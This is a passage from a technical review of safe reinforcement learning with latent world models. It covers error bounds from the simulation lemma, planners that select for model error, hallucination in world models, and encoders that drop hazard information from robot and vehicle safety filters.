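The encoder turns the user's image into a latent state $z_c$. The margin then measures how different the current latent state is from it:

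$$\ell(z;z_c)=-\cos\big(P(z),P(z_c)\big).$$

The projector $P$ is a small network that keeps the features relevant to the failure, such as object positions. The margin is −1 when the two projections point in the same direction. The state counts as a failure if the margin is at or below a threshold.

Agrawal and colleagues set this threshold with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to bound an error rate. They collect pairs of images that a user would regard as showing the same failure. The margin of a new pair from the same source is at or below the threshold with at least the chosen probability. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint, so a single value function $V(z;z_c)$ learns to handle many constraints.

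The conformal guarantee covers only whether the filter detects a failure. At run time, the filter applies the same threshold to the value function, whose errors Agrawal and colleagues assume are small.

In the car simulation, AnySafe's fallback policy kept the car safe for 92.4 percent of the starting states, compared with 90.8 percent for the latent filter trained for one obstacle. AnySafe was tested with constraints in different places and the other filter only with an obstacle in the center, so the tests weren't identical, but AnySafe's flexibility didn't noticeably reduce safety.

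Without the projector, the figure was 83.6 percent. Training the projector requires more detailed labels than "safe" or "failed", and these experiments used the positions of the car or the objects. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the constraint image is in the world model's training data, so a user can't yet rely on AnySafe to avoid an outcome absent from that data.

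## How wrong predictions lead to violations

All the agents, shields and filters described so far rely on the dynamics condition, which requires the latent dynamics to be accurate wherever the agent goes. No learned model is exact, so safety depends on how much a small error at each step can change the total cost or the probability of a violation.

### From one step to a whole episode

Suppose a real car and an imagined car start in the same state and follow the same policy. Suppose also that in every state, the learned distribution of the next state is within total variation $\epsilon$ of the true one, so their probabilities for any event differ by at most $\epsilon$. When the cars are in the same state, their next states can then be drawn jointly so that they coincide with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. After $t$ steps, the cars are therefore still together with probability at least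 $(1-\epsilon)^t\ge 1-t\epsilon$.

If one car commits a violation within $H$ steps and the other doesn't, they must have parted by then. Therefore

$$\big|\Pr(\text{violation within }H)-\Pr_\phi(\text{violation within }H)\big|\;\le\;1-(1-\epsilon)^H\;\le\;H\epsilon.$$

If each step costs at most 1, the expected costs at step $t$ differ by at most $t\epsilon$, and summing over all steps gives

$$\big|J^C(\pi)-J^C_\phi(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,t\epsilon\;=\;\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

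This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. The simple formulas let the error grow even after the two cars have certainly parted. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by keeping the factor $(1-\epsilon)^t$, and they prove that the resulting bound on discounted cost is the best possible. For $\epsilon=0.01$, the results are:

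| Quantity | Simple bound | Tighter bound | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation probability over 15 steps | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Violation probability over 1,000 steps | 10 | 0.99996 | 1 |
| Discounted cost, $\gamma=0.99$ | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |

The bound is useful over 15 steps. If the model predicts a 2 percent chance that a plan will cause a violation, the real chance is at most 17 percent. But over a full episode of 1,000 steps, the bound rules out almost nothing. To keep the gap between the predicted and real chances below 0.05 for that long, $\epsilon$ would have to be 0.00005.

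Suppose the real car has a 1 percent chance at every step of sliding into a hazard it can't leave, and the model gives this a probability of zero. Each one-step prediction is 99 percent right. The predicted cost is 0, but the real discounted cost is 49.7, the most the tighter bound allows. Most models with the same $\epsilon$ will do better, because their errors partly cancel or don't affect safety, but knowing $\epsilon$ isn't enough to show that a particular model will.

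### What the bound presupposes

The derivation puts both cars in the same state space, but a latent state learned from camera images may omit a hazard, so the latent dynamics can be perfectly accurate while the car is in danger.

The bound also assumes the correct cost function. A cost predictor that is off by at most 0.01 in every state adds $0.01/(1-\gamma)=1$ to the bound at $\gamma=0.99$, which is small compared with the 99 from errors in dynamics. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes the same imbalance between reward and dynamics errors, and says that some agents keep their imagined rollouts under ten steps because dynamics errors grow.

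The most demanding assumption is that $\epsilon$ holds everywhere. *RECREG* (2026), a shielding method, still needs the total variation to be at most $\epsilon'/H$ for every state and action. Other versions of the lemma replace the worst case with an average over the states the policy visits, either in the real environment or, as in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), in the model. This requirement is weaker, but the designer still has to know the error along a route the car may never have driven.

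Total variation is also a poor measure for models that predict a single next state, as many joint-embedding models do. If the predicted position is a millimeter off, the predicted and true distributions don't overlap and $\epsilon=1$. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for deterministic dynamics that measures the error as a distance instead. The bound requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)<1$, where $L_f$ limits how much one step can stretch the distance between two situations and $L_\pi$ limits how strongly the action depends on the state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_f=1$, $L_\pi$ must be below about 0.01, so the policy could hardly react to changes in the car's surroundings.

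### Why a low training loss does not supply ε

In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) suspects that bad rollouts often stem from the one-step error, because the training loss doesn't measure what the theory requires. Engineers often blame these rollouts on errors that compound over many steps.

The favorable case is a model that predicts a full distribution and is trained by maximum likelihood. With enough data and a suitable model class, the Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes small, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A bound of $\epsilon=0.01$ requires a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats. DreamerV3 stops reducing the divergence at 1 nat, where the bound is only 0.71.

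A small squared error between predicted and actual next states doesn't imply a small total variation. A small squared error can still be enough if the future cost changes smoothly with the state, because a slightly wrong position then leads to a slightly wrong cost. At the edge of a hazard, though, a difference of one centimeter can determine whether the car incurs a cost.

A low average error can also hide large errors in rare situations. Suppose one recorded step in 1,000 is near a hazard, and the model is completely wrong there and perfect everywhere else. The average total variation on the recordings is 0.001. If a policy takes a shortcut between hazards and spends a tenth of its steps near them, the average over its steps is 0.1, a hundred times as much. Jiang's conversion from training error to the policy's error therefore needs a limit on how much more often a situation occurs under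 the policy than in the data.

With a learned encoder, a high loss doesn't show whether the model is bad or the environment is random. Training can also lower the loss by making the encoder discard whatever is hard to predict, such as an obstacle that moves at random.

Scoring the model on predicted rewards or costs avoids this problem but creates another, which Jiang demonstrates with a counterexample. In terms of the car, a hazard lies behind a bend, on the left or the right with equal probability, and the recorded car steers left or right at random. A correct model that randomly samples the hazard's side predicts the wrong cost half the time, so its mean squared error is 1/2. A false model that predicts a cost of 0.5 on both sides has an error of 1/4, but it would predict only half the true cost for a car that steers straight into the hazard.

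### Optimization selects for model error

A planner compares many action sequences and keeps those with high predicted reward and low predicted cost. A sequence can have a low predicted cost because it is safe or because the model failed to predict a danger, and the search favors both. Suppose all 500 sequences that SafeDreamer samples would enter a hazard, and the model has an independent 1 percent chance of failing to predict the hazard in each. The chance that at least one sequence looks safe is $1-0.99^{500}$, or more than 99 percent. Real errors are not independent, but a larger search still has more chances to find a dangerous sequence that the model predicts is safe.

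Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect directly. In one task, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. The planner uses DINO-WM, a latent world model built on a pretrained image encoder, to search for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to an image of the goal. The "cost" in these experiments is the distance to the goal, so failures are missed goals, not safety violations. The researchers ran the planner on 148 problems. After every round of the search, they executed its current plan from the initial state.

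The success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39 percent after 30 rounds and 28 percent after 60. During the standard 30-round search, the predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost rose after round 11. At round 10, the difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85 percent of the predicted difference. By round 20 it was only 44 percent, so the planner was mostly selecting for model error.

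Tian and colleagues repeated the test with thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, that share was at most 8 percent, so exploitation isn't inevitable.

The researchers traced the problem in the two-room task to a mismatch in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model therefore predicted half the actual movement for each action, and the planner used actions that were too large. The validation loss looked normal. After fine-tuning on corrected positions, the planner later lost only 5 percent of the problems it had solved, down from 52 percent, and its final success rate rose to 82 percent. The same fine-tuning on the original positions reached only 42 percent on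 a smaller set of problems, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The model's predictions were a poor guide to which plans would fail. Tian and colleagues evaluated several warning scores by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failed plan above a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance. The predicted cost scored 0.51, and the best score based on predictions alone reached 0.56. Limiting the actions to the range in the training data helped only partly. A more effective repair used a small network trained to take two successive predicted states and infer the total of the actions between them. The planner then penalized plans whose actions didn't match that total. This raised the final success rate from 39 to 76 percent without changing the world model.

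Replanning after new images also helps. The unmodified planner solved 88 percent of the two-room problems when it used a shorter search and planned a second time. But replanning helps only if the agent can still reach its goal, and it cannot undo a violation such as a car driving into a hazard.

### Hallucination and where it arises

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, use "hallucination" for predictions that look plausible but depart from what would really happen. They trained a model with 350 million parameters, based on the Dreamer 4 design, on video from 200 simulated control tasks. Hallucinations arose at three stages:

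- *Perception.* The encoder and decoder already get the current scene wrong. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model reconstructed the agent and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of a maze from its training data.
- *Response to actions.* The predicted future looks reasonable but hardly depends on the action. With such a model, braking and accelerating would seem equally safe.
- *Longer rollouts.* The scene develops in an impossible way. In Pong, for example, the ball jumped back into play after a point.

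Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals that need no labels. One decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image, and measures the change. Another measures how much the prediction shifts during the last refinement steps of the generative model. The third repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the spread. They divided each signal by the usual amount of motion in the task, because busy scenes raise all three.

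On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's rank correlation with rollout quality was about 0.80 in magnitude. The signals identified tasks where the model ignored actions (AUROC 0.87 to 0.89) and tasks where the rollouts diverged (0.92 to 0.94). But the amount of motion alone reached 0.93 for divergence, so the signals added almost nothing there. The sequences were also ordinary recordings, whereas Tian and colleagues' near-chance results come from plans that an optimizer had already selected for their good predictions. Such plans are the harder case for a planner or a shield.

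Hallucinations were concentrated in situations with little training data, so Hansen and Wang first trained the model further while sampling all tasks equally often. Previously, tasks with long recordings had dominated. This change improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity and made the model more responsive to actions. They then fine-tuned the model on ten unseen tasks, using 50 new trajectories per task, collected in different ways. The table gives rollout quality relative to repeating the last frame, and the score, from 0 to 1, of a planner that used the model.

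| Source of new trajectories | Rollout quality (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Trajectories with the strongest warning signal | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

New data made the predictions much better in every case, but the model trained on random actions led to a lower task score than the model without new data. Predicting images more accurately on average therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions. The scores don't measure safety, and they come from three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

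Coverage is especially difficult for a safety model because careful driving produces few recordings of hazards. Seeking out the trajectories with the strongest warning signal could fill the gap, but it would also send the car into the situations where its model is least reliable, which is acceptable in a simulator.

Predictions with a small average error can also be badly wrong in particular parts of the image. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) examined DINO-WM's predictions patch by patch in two navigation tasks. The most suspicious fifth of the patches contained about a third of the error after one step and over 80 percent of it late in a rollout. In the two-room task, the average error per patch grew from 1.77 at step 1 to 2.83 at step 9. Their detector, trained only on real transitions, separated good from bad predictions with an AUROC of 0.80 in that task and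 0.69 in a maze. Correcting the suspicious patches at every step reduced the error by only 8 percent at first and under 4 percent by step 9, and they did not test whether the corrections help a controller. Berger and colleagues describe how rollouts drift toward familiar latent states, which makes some errors harder to notice.

### Switching between a plan and a policy

If long rollouts are unreliable, an agent can plan over a few steps and switch to a learned policy when the plan looks worse. Latyshev and colleagues built SPOWL on this idea. It plans three steps ahead with the latent dynamics of TD-MPC2 and uses learned value networks to estimate the reward and cost beyond that.

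At each step, SPOWL does the following.

1. It samples action sequences, some from its safe policy and some from a Gaussian distribution, and predicts the reward and cost of each.
2. It averages the predictions for the policy's own sequences and keeps the sequences that are at least as good on both counts. If there are none, it uses the policy's sequences.
3. It refits the Gaussian and repeats the search to obtain a plan.
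4. It compares the plan's first action with the policy's action. It executes the planned action only if the value networks estimate at least as much reward and no more cost. Otherwise it follows the policy.

The comparison replaces a fixed cost limit, which is hard to set for such short plans. With a limit of 1 per three-step plan, a 200-step episode could still accumulate about 70 violations. But if the policy that defines the new threshold is unsafe, the threshold can allow unsafe plans too.

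SPOWL never measures model error. The same value networks score both actions, and both actions depend on the same encoder, so switching between them doesn't help if the latent state omits a hazard.

Latyshev and colleagues tested SPOWL in Safety-Gymnasium on numerical sensor readings, not images. The table shows return and cost per episode after five million training steps. TD-MPC2 ignores cost. Doggo is a four-legged robot.

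| Task | SPOWL: return / cost | SafeDreamer: return / cost | TD-MPC2: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, easier goal task | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| Point, harder goal task | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| Point, pushing a box | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| Point, pressing buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| Car, easier goal task | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
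| Doggo, easier goal task | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |

On the car task, SPOWL kept most of TD-MPC2's return at about a fiftieth of the cost. SafeDreamer often had a lower cost, but it earned very little return on several tasks. SPOWL also committed many violations before reaching its low final cost. Its average cost of 0.0113 per step during training on the car task adds up to about 56,500.

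More than 60 percent of SPOWL's actions came from planning. Agents that used only planning or only the policy did worse overall, and which of the two was better depended on the task. Planning helped when the Point robot had to push a box, while the policy learned faster on the Doggo robot. On the easier Point goal task, the planning-only agent had a higher cost during training, which Latyshev and colleagues attribute to slow learning of costs from rare unsafe steps. These comparisons support combining planning with the policy, but they don't show that switching between them works by avoiding errors in the learned dynamics.

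### Which violations can be traced to model error

An agent with a perfect world model will still drive into a hazard that its cost function leaves out. Wang and colleagues warn against attributing such violations to the model. They conclude that existing evidence supports the claim that selection exposes agents to model error, but doesn't show that the model caused every later failure. A convincing test would change only the model's accuracy and count the violations.

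Tian and colleagues come closest to showing how wrong predictions lead to violations with their corrected position labels, but they counted missed goals rather than safety cost. Latyshev and colleagues did measure safety cost in an ablation that varied how SPOWL combines the estimates of several cost networks when computing its training targets. Taking the lowest estimate led to underestimated costs and dangerous violations, while taking the average worked better. The ablation traces violations to wrong predictions of future cost, though not to the latent dynamics. It also casts doubt on Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, which uses the lower of two critics' estimates.

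In their slippery-floor test, Cao and Bansal introduced a known error in the dynamics after training. The resulting collisions are therefore better evidence that wrong predictions lead to violations than a violation with an unknown cause would be. Another direct way to test this is to remove a planner's margins for model error, as in an ablation of the latent planner SLS².

Other studies only infer the cause. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) reports that safety became much worse with five-step rollouts, mainly on Point and Car tasks. On tasks that limit a simulated robot's speed, longer rollouts did not have this effect and sometimes made the agent more cautious. The paper attributes the difference to model accuracy. This is plausible because errors accumulate over a rollout, but the experiment varied rollout length, not model accuracy.

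Comparisons with exact dynamics don't isolate the effect of wrong predictions on violations either. The latent shield in He et al. differed from the shield that used the real simulator in sampling and schedule as well as dynamics. In the button task in Huang et al., a planner with exact dynamics still struggled to stay safe.

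## Safety information that the encoder discards

The encoder condition can fail even when the latent dynamics are exact. If the latent state omits a hazard, comparing predicted latent states with encodings of new observations won't reveal the omission.

### Fibers

Let $s$ be the real state, $g(s)$ the camera image it produces and $E$ the encoder, so that the latent state is $z=E(g(s))$. The fiber of $z$ is the set of all real states that the encoder maps to it:

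$$\{\,s : E(g(s))=z\,\}.$$

If the encoder uses several frames, $s$ includes the recent history. If the encoder records the car's position and speed but no hazards, each fiber contains every possible arrangement of hazards around a car with a given position and speed.

Shields, latent safety filters and latent barrier functions all use $z$ and the proposed action to decide whether the action is safe. Two real states on the same fiber have the same $z$, so the filter makes the same decision about an action in both. If the action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, the filter is wrong about one of them, however good its classifier is. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian call such a fiber contaminated. A cautious threshold makes the filter reject the action in both states, and a permissive threshold makes it accept the action in both.

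Large fibers are harmless if safety doesn't vary within them. For example, a self-driving car's encoder can discard the color of the sky because it doesn't affect whether the car is safe.

### What the camera misses and what the encoder drops

When two states have the same latent representation, the cause may be the camera or the encoder. If both states produce the same image, as with a hot pan and a cold one, no encoder can separate them, and the robot needs another sensor. If the images differ, for example because only one shows a cable on the floor, the encoder has discarded the difference, and a different encoder could recover it from the same images.

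Encoders can drop visible hazards because most training losses don't measure safety. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) notes that common image losses weight all pixels equally, so neglecting a small but important object adds almost nothing to the loss. A hazard that covers nine pixels makes up 0.2 percent of a 64-by-64-pixel image. Models that don't reconstruct images have a similar problem. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that too much abstraction can remove thin obstacles or the contact between a gripper and an object.

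*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that a joint-embedding model can minimize its training loss while its latent state omits everything a controller has to correct. The proof is for a linear system in which one part settles down by itself and another grows unless a controller corrects it. An encoder that keeps only the stable part can predict its own next latent state without error, and its latent states can have exactly the Gaussian distribution that the regularizer rewards. Both terms of the loss are then at their minimum.

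On a simulated cartpole, a controller derived from a linear approximation of a learned latent world model failed in all ten trials. Planners that searched with the same model succeeded in at least nine out of ten, so the encoder had kept at least some information about the pole.

Toso and colleagues address this by training an extra network with the encoder to infer actions from the latent states before and after them. With this network's loss added, the same kind of controller succeeded in every trial. They prove for linear systems that if the inference is exact, the encoder keeps every direction in the state space that actions can reach within the training horizon. The robot's actions can't change a fixed obstacle, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps information about it.

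### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy study information that the camera doesn't capture. They distinguish an estimation gap, where the observations don't reveal whether the system is already unsafe, from a prediction gap, where a failure is visible once it happens but can't be predicted from earlier observations.

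In an experiment designed to produce an estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The task policy left the pan there, so the safety filter had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The researchers used 180 recorded lifts to train two Dreamer world models, one on color images and the other on color and infrared images, and computed a latent safety filter in each. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the filter with only color images failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

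The color-only filter often intervened before the wax overheated, but its fallback policy then left the pan on the hotplate. In one recording, the color-only model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to a violation. Training a fallback policy in a model that makes this error does little to favor lifting the pan.

In a simulated version, a vehicle starts in a hot zone, and burn damage is visible in color images only after it leaves. The filter trained only on color images kept the vehicle in the zone until it overheated, because its fallback policy had learned to avoid images of the failure. The filter trained on both color and infrared images drove the vehicle out in time.

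In the prediction gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. More than five spilled grains counted as a failure. The camera images showed spilled rice but not the contents of the bottle. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the model that used only color images predicted a spill probability below 20 percent for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a tactile sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once.

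Kim and colleagues propose a diagnostic for each gap. The one for estimation gaps asks how much an observation $X$ reduces the uncertainty about the safety label $Y$:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}=1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is mutual information. The ratio is 0 if the observation carries no information about the label and 1 if it determines the label. The estimate comes from a linear classifier trained on the encoder's output.

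| Task | Color image | Extra sensor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax | 0.22 | 0.80 (infrared) | 0.85 |
| Rice | 0.96 | 0.22 (tactile) | 0.97 |

On the wax task, the color-image classifier was right 87 percent of the time overall, but the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe images was only 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The estimate is a lower bound on the information present, so a low value may also mean that the information is there but a linear classifier can't extract it.

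Color images score 0.96 on the rice task because spilled rice is easy to see, so this measure does not detect the prediction gap. The other diagnostic gives the model three time steps of observations, has it predict the next 16 steps without new images, and compares the predicted safety labels with the actual ones. On the wax task, the color-only model falsely predicted a violation in 15 percent of cases, versus 0.4 percent with infrared.

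On the rice task, however, the two models had nearly the same overall score (F1 of 0.988 and 0.991). The difference was clear only in the cases where they disagreed, and the model with touch was right in 75 percent of those. A designer without the extra sensor can't make that comparison, so a good overall score doesn't rule out a prediction gap.

### Extra sensors during training

A robot may have an infrared camera in the laboratory but not where it works. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a third model to reconstruct both color and infrared images from color images alone. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

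The color images were no more informative than before, and the encoder scored only 0.15 on the information measure. But the F1 score for predicting outcomes rose from 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the model with infrared input. The model seems to have learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but not how to tell how hot the wax is. It intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared input. The experiments don't separate the effect on the latent state from the effect on the dynamics.

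For the bottle, the researchers changed only the shield's threshold, using recorded spills to set it so that about 12 percent of spill-causing plans would pass. With a filled bottle, both the color-only shield and the one with touch then allowed a spill in 7 of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, the shield with touch let the robot pour in 60 percent of trials and the color-only shield in 18 percent. After the change, the missing touch information led the color-only shield to block more harmless pours instead of allowing more spills.

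During training, PIGDreamer also uses information that the deployed agent lacks, such as the positions of hazards and the robot's velocity, which the simulator supplies. One world model learns from images and another from this privileged information. A third latent representation combines the two, and training pulls the image-only latent state toward it. The cost predictor and the critics use privileged information too. After training, only the image-based model and the actor remain. Huang, Wang and colleagues avoid reconstructing the privileged information directly from the image-only latent state because they consider this less robust when that information goes far beyond what the images show.

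PIGDreamer's gains were mainly in reward. On three Guard benchmark tasks, its average return was 10.68, against 4.52 for SafeDreamer, but its average cost was slightly higher (4.59 against 4.24). Huang, Wang and colleagues describe its cost on Safety-Gymnasium as near zero, but in their comparison with model-free agents it averages 6.0 over four tasks, three times the limit of 2. Its cost on the car's goal task is 4.2 in that comparison and 0.43 in another.

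Most of PIGDreamer's improvement disappeared without latent-state alignment, so better-informed critics contributed little by themselves. On the button task, where objects move around, PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer, and neither did even an agent with access to the privileged information.

The theory behind PIGDreamer is less convincing than the experiments. Its main theorem compares the estimated values of an agent that knows the state and one that doesn't, and Huang, Wang and colleagues conclude that agents without privileged information underestimate future costs. But the proof takes a maximum over actions, which suits reward. For cost, the agent wants the minimum, which reverses the inequality. Suppose a hazard is on the left or the right with equal probability. An agent that knows the side avoids it, while one that doesn't know hits it half the time. A critic that assumed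 the agent knew the side would predict a cost of zero, which is too low for an agent that doesn't. The theorem also gives no bound on cost in the real environment.

### A failure that no monitor can detect

Extra sensors help in these experiments, but they leave open when a latent state is good enough for a guarantee. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, approach this from the other side and construct a system for which no guarantee is possible. With specific numbers filled in, it is

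$$\dot x_1=u,\qquad \dot x_2=x_1+x_2,\qquad h=1-x_1-0.5\,x_2.$$

The dots denote rates of change, $u$ is the action, and the state is safe as long as $h\ge 0$. The encoder keeps $x_1$ and discards $x_2$, so $z=x_1$. The controller receives only $z$, and in this example it always outputs $u=0$.

Consider two runs that both start with $x_1=0$. Since $u=0$, $x_1$ stays at zero in both.

- In one run, $x_2$ starts at 0 and stays there. Then $h=1$ forever, and the system is safe.
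- In the other run, $x_2$ starts at 0.1 and grows as $0.1e^t$. Then $h=1-0.05e^t$, which becomes negative after about 3 time units and keeps falling.

The latent state is zero throughout both runs, and the latent model $\dot z=u$ has no error. The latent barrier function $1-z$ therefore stays at 1 and classifies both runs as safe.

Any monitor that uses only the history of latent states and actions receives identical inputs in the two runs, so it must give identical outputs. This applies to monitors of model error and to ensembles of latent dynamics models. A longer memory of latent states doesn't help, because every entry is the same in both runs.

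A different barrier function can't fix this either. Mootz and colleagues define a certificate as a function $\phi(z)$ that never exceeds the true safety $h$ at any reachable state. But $h$ has no lower bound over the states encoded as $z=0$, so no value of $\phi(0)$ is low enough to meet this definition.

The example combines three properties: the latent state never reveals $x_2$, $x_2$ grows by itself, and safety keeps falling as $x_2$ grows. To show that the last property is necessary, Mootz and colleagues replace $x_2$ in the safety function by $\tanh(x_2)$, which never exceeds 1:

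$$h=1-x_1-0.5\tanh(x_2)\;\ge\;0.5-x_1.$$

Now $\phi(z)=0.5-z$ is a certificate. The hidden quantity still grows and the monitor still can't detect it, but its effect is limited. A filter that keeps $x_1$ at or below 0.5 is safe for every possible $x_2$, but it also rules out states with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1 that may be safe.

The other two properties also matter. If the hidden quantity shrinks on its own, a finite safety margin can cover it under the conditions of the transfer theorems. If it influences the latent state, so that $\dot x_1=u+c\,x_2$, a monitor can recover it as $x_2=(\dot x_1-u)/c$. With $c=0.01$, this calculation multiplies any error in the measured rate by 100.

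In a physical version, the cart of a cartpole must stay within 2 meters of the center of its track, but the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force applied to the cart, not on the cart's position or velocity. Mootz and colleagues ran the system twice with the same initial tilt. The cart started at rest in the center in the first run, and 1.5 meters from the center, moving at 0.5 m/s, in the second. The latent states and the model error were identical throughout, but the cart left the track on opposite sides, after 9.0 seconds in the first run and 1.8 seconds in the second.

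They also trained encoders of the cartpole's full state, 30 with an extra loss for recovering the cart's position and 30 without it. The extra loss reduced the typical error in the recovered position from 14 centimeters to less than 1. The latent dynamics had a higher average error with the extra loss (1.29 versus 0.96), though the ranges overlapped. A designer who chose an encoder for its low dynamics error could therefore have picked one that had lost the cart's position.

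The impossibility result shows that such systems exist but not that they are common. It requires a quantity that is completely hidden, whereas a trained encoder may preserve some information about it. The analysis also assumes an encoder without memory, and Mootz and colleagues leave recurrent encoders like Dreamer's for future work.

### A block that the latent state leaves out

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian tested the encoder condition on images. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with one block, which the simulator places at random in each episode. The encoder receives two consecutive 64-by-64-pixel images and the ball's position and velocity. Only the images show the block. An action consists of five pushes, and if the filter refuses it, the ball brakes. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches the block or a wall during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

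The researchers compared filters on three latent states.

- The *planner latent* comes from a joint-embedding world model trained without safety labels. Its loss includes Toso and colleagues' action inference.
- The *jointly trained latent* comes from the same kind of model, with a loss for predicting the safety label added to its training.
- The *safety latent* comes from a separate encoder trained only on safety outcomes. It has 20 numbers instead of 192, and the planner doesn't use it.

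To measure how well each latent separates safe actions from hazards, the researchers grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is

$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j>0}a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. Suppose one cell has 90 safe transitions and 10 hazards, and another has 110 safe transitions and no hazards. The overlap is $90/200$, or 45 percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse the whole first cell, and so at least 45 percent of the safe transitions.

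The measured overlap depends on the size of the latent cells. Doubling the number of cells reduced the overlap from about 96 to 85 percent for the planner latent and from about 45 to 37 percent for the safety latent. The overlap is therefore useful mainly for comparing latents at the same resolution.

The filters used in practice have a trained classifier, which can make different decisions within a cell. All three were calibrated to accept about 2 percent of hazards.

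| Measure | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

All three filters came close to the target overall, but the filter on the planner latent accepted 15.3 percent of the hazards caused by the block. Both can be true because most hazards involve walls. If the accepted block hazards make up no more than 1.8 percent of all hazards, the block causes at most about 12 percent of all hazards. The walls never move, so the ball's position and velocity are enough to predict many of the other hazards.

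A further test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner latent made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter on the safety latent was right about both scenes in 86 percent of pairs. The block was visible in the images, so the filter's failure on the planner latent came from the encoder.

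Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped much less, separating 10 percent of pairs. Mootz and colleagues don't fully explain why, but their measurements give some clues. On the planner latent, the typical distance between the two scenes of a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. Adding the labels raised this ratio to 0.011, so the encoder did respond to the block, but very weakly. On the safety latent, the ratio was 0.88.

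The label loss plausibly had to compete with the losses for prediction and action inference, which don't require information about the block. Hazards make up 16.8 percent of the recorded transitions, so those caused by the block make up at most about 2 percent. The joint model could therefore predict most labels without representing the block. The separate encoder was trained on equally few block hazards, but it had no other task. Giving the label loss more weight would test this explanation directly, but the study doesn't report such a test. The separate encoder also had a different architecture and learned to predict braking time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training it separately.

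In tests with the planner, the safety latent led to the goal being reached more often, but it didn't produce the fewest contacts. The goal rates below are for the 109 episodes in which the block didn't make the goal unreachable, and the contact rates are for all 150 episodes.

| Filter | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 1% | 3% |
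| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| Full state from the simulator | 74% | 3% | 0% |

The jointly trained latent had the fewest wall contacts, largely because its filter kept the planner from finishing 68 percent of the episodes that had a reachable goal. Whether the safety latent is the better choice depends on how bad a wall contact is compared with a robot that stops.

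The study covers one maze and one world model, with a single training run for each of the first two latents. The 2 percent calibration used random actions, so its guarantee doesn't extend to the actions the planner chooses. The classifier also affects how many safe actions are refused. One trained on the simulator's full state refused 26 percent of them, more than the filter on the safety latent, even though its input contained all the information.

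### When the dynamics lose what the encoder kept

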